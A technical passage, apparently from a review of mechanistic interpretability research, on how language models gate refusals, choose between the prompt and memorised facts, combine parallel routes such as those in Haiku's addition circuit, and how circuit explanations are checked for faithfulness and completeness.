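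The attribution graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user activate this group directly, so refusing seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activation. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball".

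The researchers then changed the "known answer" features. Together with the unmodified runs, these interventions fill all four cells of the test:

| "Known answer" features | Question about Batkin | Question about Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or inhibited | An apology | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Strong or artificially activated | A seemingly random sport, such as chess | "Basketball" |

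The random sport is good evidence that these features don't supply the answer. However, the table contains only responses, so it doesn't show whether there is an interaction in logits. The features might block or unblock the recall of Jordan's sport, or recall might proceed in either case and the apology might receive a higher logit. In the graph for Batkin, features that promote naming a sport are active, but the refusal outweighs them. If the "known answer" features only lowered the logit of the apology, their effect on the logit difference between "Basketball" and the apology would be additive.

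One could distinguish these explanations by comparing "Basketball" with "Tennis" instead. "Basketball" should lose its advantage over "Tennis" if inhibiting the features blocks recall, but keep it if the apology merely outweighs the answer.

Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Many of the interventions' effects also required activations far above those in the original prompts. The features are therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

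The same mechanism can explain some invented answers. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active. Inhibiting them made the "can't answer" features much more active and eventually led to a refusal. It seems that recognising the name suppressed the model's default refusal, although the model could not recall a paper by him. When asked about a less well-known researcher, Haiku replied that it couldn't name a paper.

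### Familiar entities in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each sparse-autoencoder feature, they calculated

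$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of entities of that kind for which the feature was active. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, and used the reverse difference to find a feature for unknown entities. The latter responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the former to the correct names.

In the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The features came from the base model, which had no chat training, so the refusals learned in chat training probably rely on a signal that already existed.

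They also found a way this signal could block recall. Some attention heads in the later layers extract facts from the entity's name, and these heads attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature on a known name reduced this attention, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. Since the attention weight multiplies whatever a head copies, lowering it would weaken any fact the head extracts. This is closer to a gate than a mechanism that only raises the logit of a refusal would be. But the same steering produced both the lower attention and the refusals, so the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. The steering vectors were also about twice as long as the activations they changed.

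Ferrando and colleagues reproduced the main findings in Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Gemma model, but the effects on refusal were weaker. The later results for Haiku come from a third company's model and a different method of finding features. Together, these results are good evidence that familiarity signals affect refusals, but how they do so may differ between models.

### Suppressing a word the model is about to copy

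A switch can also act on a single word. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because that word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps make "war" the top prediction.

The head's weights support this account. Combining its QK matrix with the vector for a predicted word gave that same word the highest attention score for 95.7% of the vocabulary. For 84.7% of words, the OV matrix placed the attended word among the ten whose logits fell most.

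To test how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from words that the model was strongly predicting, and only the part that lowered those words' logits. They then compared the resulting predictions with those of the full model:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head replaced by average}}}$$

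Here $D$ is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. The result was 76.9% on ordinary web text. This evidence is unusually broad because most circuit studies use a narrow set of similar prompts.

Whether this head is a gate depends on how strictly one applies the definition. Suppose copying raises the logit of "love" by 4 and the head then lowers it by 3. Without copying, the head has nothing to suppress. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 4 + 0 = −3, so the head acts on another computation. But it does this by writing the negative of a particular word, so it also carries content. If it always removed the same share of the copied word's logit, it would work like a volume control. McDougall and colleagues did not determine precisely when the head acts or how strongly.

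Suppression also makes ablations harder to interpret. In the example above, removing the source of the copying lowers the logit of "love" by only 1, because the suppression head's contribution of −3 disappears too. The same effect occurs in the circuit that chooses between "John" and "Mary". Removing the heads that copy the name weakened the response of two suppression heads, and this accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components.

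### Choosing between the prompt and stored knowledge

A prompt can contradict a fact the model has learned. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models the sentence "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital of Poland. The model could answer "London" from the prompt or "Warsaw" from its weights.

The search selected attention heads that directly raised the logit of either the answer in the prompt or the memorised answer, relative to the other. In Pythia-1.4b, multiplying the value vectors of a single "memory head" by −0.7 made the model give the answer in the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised answer only 4% of the time. This controls the output effectively, but the head isn't a good candidate for a gate, because it was selected for supplying evidence for the memorised answer, and a negative multiplier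 turns that into evidence against it.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that memory heads and context heads play mutually exclusive roles. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that these roles depend on the prompt. They first gave Gemma-2b prompts in which a single sentence contradicted the model's knowledge, and picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's answer. When a whole paragraph supported the false claim, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead.

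Combining interventions also gave results that adding up the effects of single heads would not have predicted. With the supporting paragraph, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Changing the most effective component raised it to 0.12, and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

#### A single direction for the choice

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the choice itself. They added an instruction either to follow the prompt or to ignore it, and fine-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families to obey. They then used pairs of prompts in which only one thing changed:

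| What changed | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Follow or ignore "The capital of France is London" | "London" or "Paris" |
| The stored fact | Ignore the statement, and ask about France or Italy | "Paris" or "Rome" |
| The statement in the prompt | Follow the statement that the capital is London or Rome | "London" or "Rome" |

In each model, they found a single direction in one layer that controls which source the model uses. Each instruction corresponds to a different value along this direction. This is the best evidence for a gate in work on conflicting knowledge, because the same two values apply to questions with different answers. For example, the value for "follow the prompt" is the same whether the question is about France or Italy, so it can't also specify the capital.

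The direction also worked in versions of the models without this fine-tuning, including base models, and on prompts with no instruction about which source to use. So fine-tuning probably did not create the direction.

In ordinary use, many details of the prompt affect whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models. Rephrasing the question to begin with "Of course" changed Qwen3-14B's share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells raised the share of answers from the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by up to 39 points in Ministral models.

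These results do not contradict the evidence for a single controlling direction, since the same switch could respond to many features of a prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so their results don't show whether wording works through that direction. Their controls also show that missing content can look like a closed gate. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the set, even without a contradiction, so they had no memorised answer to suppress when they followed a false statement about an author.

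### Deciding to give an answer at all

A model can also fail to give any of the possible answers. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) separate this from choosing the wrong one. A typical prompt assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, adds a long stretch of filler, and asks for the value of the first key. If $C$ contains the roughly 50 possible answers, $z_x$ is the logit of token $x$ and $v^*$ is the right answer, the two margins are

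$$\text{gate margin} = \max_{v \in C} z_v - \max_{x \notin C} z_x, \qquad \text{value margin} = z_{v^*} - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq v^*} z_v$$

Suppose the right answer, "apple", has a logit of 6, "banana" has 7, and the best token outside the set of possible answers has 5. The gate margin is 2 (7 − 5), so the model gives an answer from the set, but the value margin is −1 (6 − 7), so that answer is wrong.

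With 256 tokens of filler between the parts of the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 10.7% of the time. Of its errors, 65% were wrong candidates and 35% were answers outside the candidate set. Knowing which type of error a model makes also helps to predict what will fix it. On prompts with 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the assignments every 128 tokens raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. Restating them failed for a Llama model on a harder version with 2,048 tokens, because the model had stopped giving any of the candidate answers.

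However, the gate margin is calculated from the output and doesn't identify a gate inside the model. A component that adds 3 to the logit of every candidate would raise the gate margin by 3 and leave the value margin unchanged. Haiku's "say a capital" features do something similar when they promote capitals in general. Such a component supports a category by adding to the logits of its members. To show that a gate is responsible, a researcher would have to find a component that changes how the information about "apple" and "banana" affects the logits.

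### Reporting a change to the model's own activations

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, came closer to a full test of a gate. They gave a model ten labelled words and, without changing the text, added a vector for a concept to its activation at one of them. The model had to name the affected position, or answer "none" if nothing had changed, and the researchers read its answer from the first output token.

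Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B found the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the words, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are for concepts that the researchers had selected because the models located them well. Random vectors of the same size did not increase reports of a change, so the models were not responding to just any large disturbance.

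#### Searching for gate heads and router heads

The researchers searched for "gate heads" in two directions:

- For gate-on, they started with a run without the added vector and replaced the outputs of some heads with those from a run that had it. The aim was to make the model report a position.
- For gate-off, they started with the vector in place and restored the heads' normal outputs. The aim was to make the model answer "none".

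Testing every combination of heads would be impossible, so the researchers gave each head in a range of middle layers a trainable score and selected the 32 highest-scoring heads at each step. Each head was either fully selected or not when the model ran, but the researchers computed gradients as if selection were gradual so that they could train the scores. During the gate-on search, they also fixed the attention of certain later heads on the correct position, so that the search would tend to select heads that affect whether the model reports a position rather than which one it reports. The two searches ran separately, but 16 to 18 of the 32 heads they selected in each model were the same.

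The later heads are called "router heads". The researchers found one or two in each model by patching single heads and measuring how far accuracy fell. When they redirected these heads' attention to another position, that position became the most common answer on average.

Restoring the normal outputs of the gate-off heads raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects in tests on the validation data.

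#### The two-by-two test on real data

Zou and colleagues also published results for all four combinations of gate and router outputs. The table shows how often the models reported any position in runs that began without an added vector. The last two rows apply the interaction formula, first to the percentages and then to their log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$:

| Outputs taken from a run with the added vector | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
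|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Router heads only | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Gate heads only | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| Both | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| **Interaction, percentage points** | 10.6 | 0.5 | 21.4 |
| **Interaction, log-odds** | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.02 |

The gate heads have a large effect in all three models, but the interaction is clear only in Gemma. In Llama, the two sets of heads contribute almost additively. Qwen's interaction is small on the log-odds scale, and its rate in unmodified runs comes from only 180 prompts. The log-odds correction is also rough, because each percentage combines many trials with different logits. When the researchers started from runs with the added vector, the interactions in percentage points were even smaller, at 4.5, −1.2 and 8.7.

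These numbers may understate the case for a gate, since they count reports of any position and the router heads mainly affect which one the model names. A second experiment separates the two roles better. The researchers took the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with it at another:

| Position the model named | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
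|---|---|---|---|
| The one from the gate heads' run | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| The one from the router heads' run | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |

The gate heads' outputs made a report more likely without making the model name the position they came from. In Qwen, router outputs alone led to reports of any position in 14.1% of runs, so at most 14.1% could have named the router's position. Adding gate outputs from a different position raised the share naming the router's position to 38.0%. In Gemma, that share rose from at most 9.8% to 40.1%. This is strong evidence for a gate in those two models. In Llama, the share could have been as high as 42.7% with router outputs alone, so the comparison is uninformative.

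Zou and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Macar and colleagues found a similar arrangement with trained features. In that account, early features that carry evidence of a change suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise produce a default negative answer. The "can't answer" features in Haiku work in much the same way.

### When every part of the network multiplies

One objection to this work is that transformers multiply values throughout. Each attention head multiplies the information it copies by a weight, and each gated MLP neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. If any product counted as a gate, an induction head would be one, because its attention weight controls how much of the copied word reaches the output. The label "gate" would then describe the model's architecture and nothing specific to the behaviour under study.

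But a neuron's architecture doesn't determine whether it acts as a gate. A gated neuron that combines "Texas" with "capital" multiplies two pieces of content, neither of which acts as a gate for the other. An ordinary neuron without a built-in gate can still act as one. Suppose it outputs $\max(0,\, g + c - 1)$, where $g$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1. The neuron only adds its inputs and applies a threshold, but its output is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so their interaction is 1. If $g$ is a general familiarity signal and $c$ is information about a currency, $g$ acts as a gate.

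The label "gate" is informative when it predicts the results of new swaps. The same open state should let through different content, as the direction for following the prompt does for different questions. Closing the gate should lead to a predictable alternative, such as a refusal or the memorised answer. If it produces nonsense instead, the intervention may have damaged the model. Finally, the component should move between its open and closed states on ordinary prompts. Evidence from strong steering is weakest on this last point, because a large enough push along any of many directions might make a model refuse.

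It also helps to name the computation that the gate controls. If Haiku's "known answer" features gate refusals, activating them should remove an apology. If they also gate factual recall, inhibiting them should weaken "Basketball" relative to "Tennis". The published interventions support only the claim about refusals.

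## Separating routes that run at the same time

A model can use several routes to the same answer on the same prompt. Haiku, for example, has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. A researcher therefore has to measure how much each route contributes, and check whether that share changes between prompts or after an intervention.

### Two routes through one sum

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. To label the features involved, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign. A feature for sums near 92 shows up as a diagonal band, and a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 shows up as a regular grid of points.

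In simplified form, the attribution graph has two branches:

- The size route starts from the rough size of the two numbers. It leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to features for a sum near 92.
- The last-digit route starts from the 6 and the 9. It leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to features for a sum ending in 5.

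The researchers call the middle features "lookup table" features because each one links a property of the inputs to a property of the sum. The one on the last-digit route is an entry in the addition table for one-digit numbers.

Neither route is enough alone. A sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 85 or 105. But if the estimate of 92 is accurate to within five, 95 is the only number that fits both. With invented contributions to the logits, the combination might look like this:

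| Possible answer | Size route | Last-digit route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 92 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 95 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 105 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If these were the only candidates, 95 would have a probability of 26% with the size route alone, 33% with the last-digit route alone, and 81% with both. In Haiku, the routes also combine before the output, in features for sums whose last two digits are 95.

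The lookup step is necessary because a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. Let $p(a,b)$ be the total input for the sum $a+b$, measured relative to the threshold. Since each number contributes separately,

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model avoids this by first detecting specific combinations of inputs and then merging those that give the same result.

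Interventions on Haiku support the division into two routes. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit branch but left the size branch mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size branch without affecting the last-digit branch. The exact wrong answers are harder to explain. Adding 9 to itself would give the 8 in 98, but when the researchers suppressed the 9 instead, the model answered 91, and adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2.

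When asked how it got 95, Haiku described something different, the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for its answer contained the same features as before. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence about the routes it used.

### The same feature outside explicit sums

The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 is also active in texts with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it is active where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and should end at minute 45. In a financial table, it is active where a cost of about $26,900 is due to rise by about $9,000.

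The least obvious example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. By the journal's numbering, volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. The attribution graph for the year contains five features from the simple sums, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

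This swap is good evidence that the feature is an abstraction, because it changed the last digit of a date just as it would change the last digit of a sum. The researchers tried the swap only on the citation, and for the tables they showed only that the feature was active. They also don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

The result of a lookup can also be a latent state. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but they also feed into features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features indicate that the expression has another step and favour using 9 as an intermediate result.

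### Facts as sums of contributions

Models also seem to recall facts by adding up separate contributions. In one of Anthropic's smaller research models, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features had a large effect on the logit of the answer, "basketball", but a smaller effect on the other group of features. We would expect this if the two groups support the answer in parallel.

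*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found the same arrangement, which it calls the "additive motif", across a small dataset of facts. Several distinct mechanisms each raise the logit of the correct answer, and none is sufficient alone. In the Kyoto example, one mechanism might raise the logits of words associated with Kyoto, such as "yen" and "temple", while another raises the logits of currencies, such as "yen" and "złoty", so only "yen" would receive both increases.

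In the three-step account of recall described earlier, the relation selects an attribute from what the model has gathered about the subject. In the additive account, no component has to combine the subject with the relation, because the sum does this at the end. Both accounts can be partly true of the same model. The paper's suggestion that the additive motif is common in other tasks remains a conjecture. The paper also identified mechanisms that earlier, narrower studies of recall had missed.

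Shone and Dunlap found several interpretable paths to a fact at the level of single neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represented related concepts, although some researchers had taken this kind of spread as a sign that individual neurons would be uninterpretable.

The number of neurons that must be changed to alter a model's answer doesn't show how those neurons work together. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 and each neuron adds 0.4 to its lead. Removing any one neuron leaves the answer unchanged, but removing eight makes the model wrong. Backup neurons that become active only after an ablation could produce the same result. In both cases, a neuron can matter even if removing it alone doesn't change the answer.

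Routes that run together may also favour different answers. Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia. The prompt did not name preeclampsia, but features for it were active, along with features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders.

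When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the top suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those other disorders. A weaker route had apparently been present all along and now determined the answer. This is a single case study, and on similar medical prompts the model seemed to combine many rules of thumb, some less clinically sound than others.

### One task, several circuits

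The balance between routes can also change with the prompt. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) tested this on the John-and-Mary task. They wrote 3,000 prompts using 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and traced a separate circuit for every prompt the model got right.

Their method starts from components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, it finds a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal lowers the head's attention to a given word below a threshold. It then traces the sources of those signals in the same way. To compare two circuits, the researchers calculated the share of all their connections that appeared in both. A connection counted as shared only if it carried the same signal in both circuits.

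They found no single circuit in any of the three models:

| Model | What separated the circuits |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Mainly which name came first |
| Pythia-160M | Mainly the wording |
| Gemma 2 2B | Neither factor clearly |

In GPT-2 small, prompts that begin "When John and Mary" and prompts that begin "When Mary and John" fall into two families when John is the giver in both. This split is plausible because the signal that inhibits "John" depends mostly on where the name first appeared. In Gemma, circuits for prompts from the same template were hardly more alike than circuits for any two prompts, so Gemma may respond to finer details.

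For each family, the researchers chose the traced circuit with the smallest average distance to the others as its representative. This is safer than averaging the circuits, because the chosen circuit comes from an actual prompt. They compared the representatives and found that some signals recur across families, while elsewhere different heads play similar roles.

Tigges and colleagues similarly traced what activates single neurons and how later neurons use their output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A minority had several important modes, so the role a researcher finds for one of these neurons depends on which prompts they choose.

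#### Different circuits with the same function

Two different circuits can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models the same task and varied only how common the tokens were. The models had to copy from a repeated sequence, such as A B C D … A B C, where the next token is D. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token appeared in the training data, then used an automatic method to find circuits for each band and for a mixed control.

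Running the search three times for each condition gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, but models did not appear to copy rare words in a different way. Connections found only for one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between bands.

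The researchers call this "phantom specialization". It probably comes from the search method, which removes connections that seem to have little effect. If either of two connections is enough, the method can remove one but must then keep the other. A small difference in the data can determine which one it keeps. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. Ablations in six of these models confirmed that the rules used different groups of components, and the tests detected the difference in all six. In the copying task, the tests could have missed an advantage for a circuit's own band of less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.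 The tests also didn't cover individual features or token positions.

Many evaluations test circuits by whole components, so they keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

These results don't refute those of Franco and colleagues, who varied the sentence's structure and wording. But they suggest also testing one family's representative circuit on prompts from another family. If it works equally well there, the families may be different selections from one redundant mechanism.

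#### Circuits that replace one another during training

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* provides a case in which the circuits do carry out different computations. Its small transformers, which predict Markov chains, can generalise from the current sequence, or they can work out which training chain produced it and recall that chain's transitions. Either strategy can use the frequency of single states or of pairs:

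| Strategy | From single states | From pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise | Predict states in proportion to how often they have occurred | Find earlier occurrences of the current state and predict what followed them |
| Recall | Identify the chain by its common states, then retrieve its transitions | Identify the chain by its transitions, then retrieve them |

The number of chains in the training data and the length of training largely determine which circuit a model uses. Early in training, the models mostly predict from the frequencies of single states. With few training chains, they then switch to recall. With many, they switch abruptly to an induction head, which generalises from pairs. With an intermediate number, the induction head appears first and recall later replaces it.

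The circuit a researcher finds may therefore depend on when training stopped. The test data also matter because the induction head still predicts well on sequences from chains outside the training set, while the recall circuits fail. The study doesn't show that a model chooses among all four circuits for each prompt.

### How a model compensates for an ablation

In self-repair, later components restore part of the effect lost to an ablation. The backup heads in GPT-2 small's John-and-Mary circuit do this, so removing the main name mover heads has a small effect that greatly understates what those heads normally contribute.

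To measure self-repair, a researcher can run the ablation twice. In the first run, all later components and the final normalisation stay at their original values, so the drop in the logit difference is the component's direct effect. In the second run, everything downstream can respond, which gives the total effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}$$

If the logit difference falls by 3 in the first run and by 0.5 in the second, later components have restored 2.5. This comparison works best for components that affect the output directly. For an early component, the total effect also includes its normal influence on later components, so the gap between the two runs reflects both that influence and self-repair.

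Compensation can arise even when no component has the function of repairing others, despite what the term suggests. For example, the suppression heads described earlier have less to suppress after the ablation. Normalisation has a similar effect. If removing a head lowers the root mean square of the final vector from 2.0 to 1.8, normalisation makes the remaining contributions 11% larger than before.

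To tell a backup route from a parallel route that was already active, a researcher can record each later component's contribution before and after an ablation. A parallel route contributes about the same amount in both runs, while a backup contributes much more in the second. Without this comparison, a researcher who sees a correct answer after the ablation could credit the backup with work that the removed route normally does.

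### A procedure for separating routes

The first step is to sort the prompts before averaging anything, for example by wording, the order of names, or how familiar the subject is. A researcher can also cluster circuits traced on individual prompts, but should check the clusters on prompts not used to form them. Repeating the search within each group shows how much circuits vary by chance, and running each group's circuit on the other groups shows whether the differences between circuits matter.

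The next step is to ablate each suspected route singly and then both together. Replacing activations with those from a suitable contrast prompt is usually safer than setting them to zero, which may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. If $E_A$, $E_B$ and $E_{AB}$ are the resulting drops in the logit difference, the excess is

$$\text{excess} = E_{AB} - (E_A + E_B)$$

This is the interaction from the test for gates with its sign reversed. With invented numbers, three simple arrangements give clearly different results:

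| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B contribute independently | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Either can replace the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| A and B are steps in one route | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

In the second row, ablating one route at a time would make it seem that neither matters much. In the third row, adding the single effects would count the same route twice. A negative excess can also mean that A and B are separate inputs to a step that needs both. The researcher can distinguish these cases by checking whether suppressing A changes B's activity. In the addition circuit, suppressing the last-digit features left the size features mostly intact, so neither set is an earlier step in computing the other.

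Prompts have to be sorted by the route they use before their effects are averaged, because a mixture of prompts can look like independent contributions from both routes. Suppose half the prompts use only route A, half use only route B, and removing the route in use lowers the logit difference by 5. The average drop is 2.5 without A, 2.5 without B, and 5 without both. The joint drop equals the sum of the separate drops, so the excess is zero, as if both routes contributed on every prompt, even though each prompt used only one.

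The choice of comparison answer can also hide a route. In the invented numbers for 36 + 59, the answer 95 leads 85 by 3 points, all from the size route. It leads 92 by 2 points, because the last-digit route adds 3 and the size route subtracts 1. A researcher who compared 95 only with 85 would conclude that the last-digit route plays no part. Including wrong answers that each route would favour if it acted alone helps avoid this mistake.

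Testing every pair of routes may miss a backup that appears only after three are turned off. Three routes have eight combinations of on and off, and ten have 1,024, so in practice researchers have to group components before testing them jointly.

### Are models mostly tables of shallow circuits?

Lookup features for sums and additive contributions to facts suggest more broadly that a model consists largely of short, memorised computations. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes a behavioural version of this idea, in which a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity should then predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. One example of a rare task is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules.

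This theory concerns success and failure, so it doesn't specify any circuits. It also needs a measure of similarity that is independent of the result. Otherwise, one could explain any success by saying that the training data must have contained something similar enough.

Some alignment researchers have informally discussed the idea that a model is a huge collection of circuits, each only a few steps long, packed together in superposition. One argument for this is that the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass, while each layer is wide enough for many circuits to work side by side. Critics reply that the weights have to implement every circuit, which limits the number of circuits much more than the space for features does.

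The way Haiku adds numbers is probably the best evidence for the view. The model combines several rough rules, and almost none of its features represent the full answer until the last layers. Models also have difficulty combining two separately learned facts, which fits the view because a table of facts has no entry for a combination that never occurred.

Even in addition, the lookup table is only part of the computation. A hundred pairs of digits cover the last digit of all 10,000 sums, so the model has not memorised each sum separately. The same entry also works for dates and costs. To use it for the year of a journal volume, the model has to derive suitable numbers from the journal's history and the volume number. The lookup alone can't explain that step, because other circuits have to prepare its input.

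Attribution graphs can also make a computation look shallower than it is. Anthropic's researchers compared cross-layer and single-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with single-layer ones. One path through seven "Copenhagen" features disappeared because the cross-layer version merged them. Much of that path was repetition, but the merging also hid how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthened each other across layers.

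The interventions described earlier provide better evidence for composition. Swapping Texas for California in Haiku and patching a longer calculation in Claude Opus 4.5 both showed that later steps used intermediate results. Arora and colleagues also steered the intermediate steps of the Dallas task through neurons in an open model, so the two-step structure isn't just a product of trained features. The graph for (4 + 5) × 3 suggests a similar chain, but no intervention confirms it.

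Short circuits are compatible with composition. The route from Dallas to Texas to Austin may consist of two lookups, and it is still composition because the second depends on the result of the first. It is not yet clear how long such chains can become within one pass, but the multi-hop tests described earlier suggest that the limit is rising with newer models. When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token starts another pass through all the layers, so a task can take many more steps than a single pass allows.

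## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

A circuit can reproduce a model's answers without matching how the model computes them. If a researcher concludes that a model reaches "yen" through an internal representation of Japan, and lists the heads and neurons involved, a reader should check three things before accepting this: whether those components are enough to produce the answer, whether the list omits anything the model uses, and whether every item on it is needed.

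### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, turned these questions into formulas to test their John-and-Mary circuit. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F$ is the average logit difference when averages replace the outputs of all removed components, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the set of components $K$:

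$$\text{faithfulness gap} = |F(M) - F(C)|$$

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

$$\text{minimality}(v, K) = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

A circuit is faithful if the first number is small. It is complete if the second number is small for every set $K$ inside the circuit, so the circuit and the model behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. It is minimal if, for every component $v$, some set $K$ makes the third number large.

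For example, suppose a model has two routes, A and B, and either is enough for a logit difference of 5. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit falls to 0 while the model stays at 5, so the incompleteness is 5. A circuit with both routes passes this test. Removing A from that circuit changes nothing while B is present, but lowers the difference from 5 to 0 once B has been removed. The same is true of B when A has been removed, so both routes count as necessary.

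The John-and-Mary circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. It also looked complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. However, a search for the most damaging sets found an incompleteness of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and suppression heads had a gap of only 0.1, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But it was the worse explanation, because removing whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete.

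Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John" again. They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

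### What replaces the missing parts

To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to put something in place of everything outside it, and this choice can change the score. Suppose "yen" leads "Japanese" by 5 on the Kyoto prompt. The claimed circuit supplies 3 of this, and a head outside it, which signals that the answer is a currency, supplies the other 2:

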